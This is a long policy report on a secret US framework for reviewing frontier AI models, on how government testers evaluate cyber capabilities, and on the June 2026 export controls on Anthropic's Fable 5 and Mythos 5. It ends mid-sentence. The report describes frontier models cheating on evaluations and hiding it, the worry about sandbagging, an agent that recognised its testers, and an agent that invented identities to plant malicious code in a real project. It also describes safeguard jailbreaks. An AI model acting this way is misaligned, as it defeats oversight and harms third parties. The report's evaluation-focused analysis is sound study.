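On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the text with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that more than ten companies took part and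 that ONCD hosted the meeting.

Everything known about the contents comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings and spoke anonymously. The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). According to its sources, a covered model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". By contrast, the order refers only to cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open models. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons or military planning. Unless the classified benchmark supplies the missing definitions, officials have wide discretion over which models to call covered.

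*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. Axios adds that the framework expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. The exemption covers the models whose release is hardest to undo, though there are practical reasons for it. The open models that most worry Washington come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit them to the NSA, and in August open models still trailed the best closed ones. But an American company that built an open-weight model with dangerous cyber capabilities could apparently publish it without the review that a safer, closed model would get.

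Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Evaluators then see roughly what users will get, including the safeguards. But a developer that has already scheduled a launch has little time to retrain the model, and its own employees may have been using it for months.

The reports also say that during the 30 days, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. In Axios' words, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework covers some of the internal use that most AI rules leave out, and would considerably burden companies that use their newest models to write code. "Employees" could also mean government employees, since the order asks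 for insider-risk protections when officials get access. Outsiders can't tell which reading is correct without the text.

Several administration officials take part in the review, and no single office runs it. The Yicai report names Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as joint leaders. The list of trusted partners is unknown, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify.

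### The decision not to publish

The order requires a classified benchmark, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. Asked about this on August 3, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details. The White House declined to comment and gave no public reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling".

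The order provides for a secret benchmark, and there is a reasonable argument for one. If the exact tests were known, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks American officials consider most dangerous. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for rules such as how long a review may last or how a hospital can apply to become a trusted partner, because it is hard to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing them.

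De Mooy points to export rules as a precedent for separating the two. For decades, the government has published technical limits in those rules, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests that officials likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with annual figures on how many models they reviewed, for how long and with what outcome. A public threshold for cyber skill would be harder to write than one for key length, because key length is a plain number and a model's measured skill depends on the tests used, but officials could publish the annual figures without such a threshold.

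Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, had already sent nine questions in a letter dated August 3 and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked how a company could contest a restriction, whether independent experts could help with the benchmark, how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and under what authority officials informally asked developers to change their models. They argued, largely on commercial grounds, that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one. They asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set by statute.

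On September 9 a coalition of 28 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the president. Its members ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The coalition accepted that the government may have to withhold some portions of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, pointing out that Congress needs them while it writes its own rules. In October two Democratic senators asked how much influence the industry had had on the text, Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

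### An advantage for large developers

The coalition also argues that secrecy helps the largest companies, as does Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, writes that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Forlini's sources mention "a variety of smaller companies" at the August 4 meeting, so not all of them were left out, but only three companies are known to have commented on the draft.

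Companies that have read the framework can plan their training and launch dates around a review, while others may discover late in development that their model is covered, or may delay a launch for a review they did not need. The three companies that saw the draft could also steer it toward practices they already followed. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models marketed as "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model to earn the same label.

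The review also burdens the companies that take part. They may wait up to 30 days, restrict access to a valuable model and open it to government inspection, while an exempt competitor can launch when it likes. Nolan notes that some observers expect the exemption to help companies that are trying to catch up. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger. No study has shown customers moving to reviewed models, and the leading developers had large advantages in money and computing power before the order existed.

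Publication would remove much of the unfairness without weakening the review, because every developer could then plan for it. The review would still serve as a government seal of approval unless officials also made clear what it had not tested.

If both the list of trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them are secret, outsiders would also have difficulty detecting favoritism of any kind. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

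### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over democratic institutions, asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on September 1. The group argues in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen and that companies shut out of early access cannot learn why. It also contrasts the handling of the framework with that of the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Evaluators now working on that kind of failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it.

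According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the defendants are ONCD, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms given to companies that join GOLD EAGLE, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

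On October 30, ONCD answered that the agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The list of withheld records gives the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date, July 31, and its length, seven pages. Forlini had been unsure in August whether the text was final. The date fits the White House's statement that the framework was finished on time.

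The agencies rely on three exemptions in the law: Exemption 1, for properly classified information; Exemption 3, for information that another statute keeps secret; and Exemption 5, for internal deliberations and legal advice. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Parts of it may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. Exemption 5 is also an awkward fit because it normally protects advice and drafts more than a policy the government has adopted and shown to outside companies. A judge can review these claims and order the release of anything the agencies have wrongly withheld.

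No official release or leak of the full text was known by early December 2026. Developers who had not attended the August meetings still had only the order itself and anonymous accounts.

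## What the tests measure and when an upgraded model is tested again

The NSA's benchmark for covered models is classified, so outsiders cannot know which tasks it contains. UK AISI and CAISI have published much more about their tests, and these accounts are the best available evidence of what officials can learn about a model in a few weeks.

### How a government test runs

Testers often work on a version of the model with weakened safeguards. NIST says CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. UK AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers. Until this summer, AISI's cyber tests also gave models open internet access because a human attacker would have it, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

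Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model that fails a task given a bare instruction may succeed with a better prompt, extra training on similar tasks, or scaffolding, which is software that lets it run commands, manage files and check its own results. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists these techniques and says the institute had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later grade, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and grading.

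The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string. UK AISI sets them at four levels of difficulty, from beginner to expert. Exploit-development tasks start from a known flaw and measure how far the model can get in exploiting it. ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It grades each attempt by the stage the model reaches. The first stages are reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Later stages are reading and writing the program's memory at will and taking over its flow of control. In the final stage, the model runs code of its own choosing on the target.

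A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to combine many such skills. The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview completed in April, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to go from reconnaissance to a full takeover.

Safeguard testing requires the classifiers to be on. Specialists try to get harmful help from the model and record how long a bypass takes to find and how widely it works. Britain's testers have seen safeguards improve, but they found some form of bypass for every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, though this resistance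 matters little once users run the model themselves.

In 2024, UK AISI described a pilot with three tiers of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they show a worrying increase in ability, specialists spend one or two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks. A large jump leads to full expert red-teaming and sometimes to trials that compare people working with and without the model, which can take several weeks. Putting a model through all three tiers in sequence would probably take longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

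The developer gets feedback, and the public may get a summary. UK AISI does not certify systems as safe, because it thinks the science of testing is not developed enough to be confident that they are.

### Results for the models of 2026

The Last Ones has become a common yardstick because UK AISI has run many models through the same 32 steps, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview each completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview completed it 6 times, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished it. In a joint assessment with UK AISI, CAISI (2026) reported that the most capable American models then averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

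Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, the newer one would have led by at least 6 successes to 3 by chance in almost one comparison in five. The stronger evidence of improvement is that only the newer version completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial plant.

Private testers have measured large jumps too. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested two OpenAI models on 226 challenges based on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category.

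The measured gap between two models depends on which tests are used to compare them. In May CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that this figure was based on nine public benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and cybersecurity, and one internal coding test. UK AISI looked only at cyber skills and found DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Both estimates may be right, but a rule that exempted models "more than six months behind" could cover or exempt DeepSeek V4 Pro depending on which tests were used.

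### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

A model may fail a task because testers stopped it too early. No model finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. About 8% of the institute's narrower cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Small budgets reduce performance most on long tasks, and newer models gain more than older ones when the budget is raised. A budget that was adequate for testing an older model could therefore miss much of what a newer one can do.

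UK AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. But if a legal threshold were set at eight hours, the same model would fall below it on the small budget and above it on the large one.

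A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. When Mythos Preview first failed Cooling Tower, it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the AI Security Institute did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Testers can find such causes only by reading transcripts, the logs of everything a model did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much more a model could do with better engineering.

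A success is better evidence than a failure, but that evidence is still limited. The Last Ones has no active defenders, its designers built in a path to the goal, and the model doesn't have to break in from outside.

Some tests have also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of UK AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, even on the small budget. On larger budgets, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years "are saturated in months". When two versions of a model both score near 100%, a test cannot show which is more dangerous. UK AISI is building harder ranges with active defenses. The NSA will also have to keep renewing its benchmark, and outsiders won't know whether it has.

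### How models behave under test

Some high scores come from cheating. In July, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures because the automated monitor can miss cases. CAISI found the same problem on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, where GPT-5 got the answer from the internet three times.

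UK AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. It cannot rely on asking the models instead, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute warns that faster release schedules may leave too little time for these checks. Cheating also significantly affected an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

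Testers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. A model might do this if it could recognize an evaluation and had a reason to look harmless. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April, an AI agent inside an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The experiment did not show sandbagging, but an agent that can recognize its tester could more easily underperform on purpose. The institute has also tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

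Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In late July, UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access enabled and the developers' classifiers turned off. In 10 runs, agents took actions against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm and could not tell to what extent the agent believed it was still in an exercise.

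UK AISI has since restricted internet access in its cyber ranges and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These precautions are sensible, but they make the tests somewhat less realistic. A model that can't download a tool it needs may fail a task that it would complete for a criminal with an ordinary internet connection.

### Which changes should prompt a new test

The newer Mythos Preview was a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved after further training, with the same name. UK AISI concluded from the checkpoint's results that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

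A rule that required a new test for each new version name would have missed that checkpoint, though it would be easy to apply. Because developers choose the names, they could also avoid a review by keeping the old name, or cause an unnecessary one by renaming a model that had barely changed. Testers have not always waited for a new name. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested what they called the "upgraded" Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it under the existing name.

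Training compute, the measure in President Biden's 2023 order, is harder to manipulate than a name. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's small model o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that a 2024 California bill set as its threshold. The same model also does better with more computing power to work on a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

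Compute is an even worse guide to how much an upgrade changes a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behavior, took 10 to 20% of total training compute. A developer could therefore redo all of it, and make the model much better at hacking, while adding a fifth or less to the total. Compute is also difficult to count, because regulators would have to decide whether to include compute spent on failed training runs or on producing artificial training data.

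A capability score is closest to what governments care about, and Executive Order 14409 uses one to decide which models are covered. Developers use similar triggers. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" cyber category if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first said only that it could not rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that by launch the company had concluded that the model met the threshold and had strengthened its safeguards. A score is an awkward trigger, though, because somebody has to test an upgraded model to find out whether it needs testing. The score also depends on the token budget and on whether the tasks are still hard enough.

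A trigger based on changes to tools or safeguards would cover upgrades that don't change the model's weights. In 2024 UK AISI listed web search, links to other software and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) among the changes that might justify another test. Changes to safeguards matter as much. Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos with added protections, so loosening those protections would give more people access to dangerous abilities even if the model's scores stayed the same. But developers often adjust classifiers and tools, and only they know when. UK AISI also listed events outside the developer's control, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, which can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

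No single trigger is good enough, but the triggers could be used in sequence. A developer would report any change in training, tools or safeguards that might matter. Testers would then run a short set of automated tasks on the changed parts, and would do a full review only if they found a marked rise in ability or a weaker safeguard. UK AISI's tiers already work this way for new models. It is unknown whether the unpublished American framework does so for upgrades.

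### "Modified" models in EU and Californian rules

EU rules treat a company that upgrades its own model differently from one that modifies another company's. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes anything the original developer does after the main training run, including fine-tuning, as "part of the same model's lifecycle, never a new model". Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, but the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, say this is "not necessary for every modification".

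For such a company, the test is whether the modification leads to a "significant change" in the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Regulators generally presume such a change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. The European Commission uses the same threshold in its *General FAQ* and expects few companies to cross it. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

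The original developer still has duties when it upgrades a model. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires a risk assessment before a new high-risk model and "ahead of a significant update of an existing one", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, but a developer can skip them if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. If both versions score near the maximum, they will look equally safe even when the upgrade is more capable, so the exemption is reliable only when the benchmarks can measure the difference.

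California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), the report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it may come out on the day of release. "Substantially modified" could cover new tools or a large gain in ability as well as further training. The developer first decides whether a change is substantial and writes the report itself, so the reporting duty does not give government testers a chance to examine the upgrade before customers do.

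### Regulating the developer instead of each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these definitions by regulating companies. Their proposal, written before Ball joined the White House science office, would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeded a set amount. They expect this to cover five to ten American firms. The rules would deal mainly with how a company works, including how it protects its technical secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

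This approach, called entity-based regulation, suits upgrades well. An inspector could check how a company decides which changes need testing, examine a sample of its decisions and penalize it for letting a dangerous change through. Whether an update was "new" or "substantial" would matter much less, and the rules would cover a small model like o1-mini because of who made it.

But spending is also a proxy. A company could stay under the limit by training cheaply on the answers of a rival's model, or by modifying an open-weight model that someone else paid to build. Inspecting a company's procedures also does not reveal what a particular upgrade can do, so somebody still has to test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might apply to individual models, and they do not want their approach to replace all others. SB 53 already combines rules based on the model with rules based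 on the company. According to ZwillGen, it places duties on developers of frontier models and extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

### How many reviews would run at once

Google released four models in about seven weeks to November 18, 2026, by the count of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Suppose that all four had counted as covered models and that each had used the full 30 days of review. The average number of reviews under way is the rate of submissions multiplied by the length of a review:

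(4 models ÷ 49 days) × 30 days ≈ 2.4 reviews

Google would thus have had two or three models under review at any time, with a new one arriving about every 12 days. Parallel reviews need not reduce the number of models Google releases in a year, but each requires staff, secure computers and time to read transcripts. At that pace, Google alone would submit about 30 models a year. CAISI had completed a little more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. If all five developers that have agreements with CAISI released models as quickly, about 12 reviews would run at once.

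These figures are upper limits, since cheaper models might fall below the threshold and 30 days is a maximum. Screening would reduce the load further. If three of Google's four models needed only a 14-day automated check and the fourth needed the full 30 days, the average would fall to about 1.5 reviews. But if Google also upgraded each model once in the same period, and each upgrade needed a 14-day check, the average would rise to about 2.6.

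## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government tested Fable 5 before Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Anthropic says that American officials, UK AISI and private firms had together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model because another company had found a way around those safeguards.

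### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that screen for distillation attempts and for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards, so to prevent misuse Anthropic at first limited access to members of Project Glasswing.

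Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers too strict. They block harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a wide "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get answers only to requests within this margin, from narrow and universal ones. Outside researchers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting flaws. But UK AISI had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing.

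### From launch to shutdown

Some officials already distrusted the way Anthropic chose its users. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organizations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

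In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had money to lose from a shutdown. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

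Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required an individual license before the company could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

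The license requirement also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could not let its own foreign employees use the models. The requirement did not apply to every employee born abroad, however. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that one of the company's best-known researchers, who was rumored to be locked out of the models, holds a green card and so counted as a US person.

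The order did not bar American customers from using the models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Even users on an American company's account might be foreign employees. Serving a single foreign user by mistake could have brought penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Palyekar, 2026).

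Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of the roughly 200 organizations with the older Mythos Preview could still use it. According to Outlook Business, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to use the model but could not access it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, lost little hacking ability.

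### The letter of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff held daily video meetings with officials and met them at the Commerce Department on June 15. Herrera and Nolan write that the two sides had reached an impasse by June 16. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown then met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed out of the talks to reduce friction.

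On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a limited set of users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which allowed access for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

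Under the letter, access depended on the user's organization instead of the user's nationality. A French engineer at an approved American company could now use Mythos 5, but a French company still needed a license. Anthropic could apply this rule because it knew which organizations it was serving, and it no longer had to check their employees' passports.

Fable 5 remained under the original order, so it came back later than Mythos 5 even though it had more safeguards. The letter gave no reason, but the difference in users explains much of the delay. A jailbreak of the cyber safeguards did not matter for Mythos 5, which had none and relied on vetting its users. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Amazon had got around the safeguards that made its public release acceptable. Wingrove and Metz read the delay as a sign that officials were still wary of making such a model broadly available,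 even with limits.

Mythos 5 was also more useful than Fable 5 for the government's immediate purpose of securing its systems. On June 12, an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks. Mythos found flaws in classified government systems within hours during an authorized exercise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Agencies and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5 to find and repair such flaws, whereas Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked much of that work.

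Because access returned in two steps, for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use the model without cyber safeguards but still needed a license for the version that had them.

### The withdrawal on June 30

On June 30, 18 days after the order, Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". He added that neither model still needed a license, including for deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal the same day and restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. S&P Global (2026) describes the restriction as partially reversed, but Lutnick's statement withdrew all of it.

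Access to Mythos 5 nevertheless remained limited. As of June 30, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organizations. The company said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to its other domestic and international partners, although the law no longer required permission for foreign ones.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is good evidence for letting Fable 5 return. But if CAISI thought as highly of the old safeguards as of the new ones, its opinion also weakens the case for having withdrawn the model. Outsiders know CAISI's view only through Anthropic's summary, so they can't tell what CAISI tested or how much the new classifier improved the result.

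In his letter, Lutnick also relied on promises from Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three: Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. In its own, longer list, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the chance to test safeguards before release, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for government research.

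None of the announced changes let Anthropic distinguish American users from foreign ones, and foreign users regained access to the model along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company had dealt with access by foreign nationals.

### Two accounts of the same events

The officials' version comes from David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and from unnamed officials. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) includes Sacks's statement. The unnamed officials spoke to Axios and to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports Lutnick's stated fear about foreign militaries. Anthropic's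 version comes from its two statements and from people close to the company.

| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | The government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order. | The government knew the launch date and did not object. One person says it tested the model and approved its release. |
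| First contact on June 12 | Officials spent hours from early that day trying to get the model withdrawn. | Officials called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. |
| The company's response | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. | The company never refused to fix a problem, and its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. |
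| What the bypass unlocked | It opened the full cyber abilities of the underlying model. | It revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. |
| The danger | Military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. | The safeguards made Fable 5's risk comparable to that of models already on the market. |

Some of these statements are compatible. Anthropic admits that it argued on June 12 that the bypass was simple and worked on other models, and Fable 5 was still running when the 90 minutes ended. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could call this a refusal, while the company could say it was still waiting to learn what to fix. But the two accounts of when the first contact took place can't both be right, unless the morning's conversations and the 1 p.m. call involved different people.

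The most important dispute is over what the bypass let Fable 5 do. In its second statement, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had identified a number of software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. A Chinese intelligence service would therefore not have needed Fable 5 to do the work described in Amazon's report.

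These results show that the examples in the report were easy, but not what the same bypass would yield on a hard target, which is what worried officials. A better test would be to try the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can exploit and see whether Fable 5 succeeds. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results from such a test. The officials who say the bypass opened everything have published no results either.

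Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, is the only named outsider known to have read Amazon's report and commented on it. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, and that every AI model needs to be able to give defenders this kind of help. Her judgment carries weight because she read the report itself, though Anthropic chose to show it to her. It also covers only Amazon's finding, and nothing comparable is known about what the other five companies told officials.

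Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer could meet the standard applied to Fable 5. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That follows if the rule applies to every model, but an administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not pass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, a narrow jailbreak matters more in a more dangerous model.

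That answer would have exempted most models in June, but it applies to more of them as other developers catch up. On the day the government partially lifted the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. The answer also holds only if a jailbreak gives access to the model's strongest abilities, because a stronger model adds no danger if the jailbreak unlocks only work that a weaker model can do.

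A scale for the severity of jailbreaks would help to settle such disputes. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

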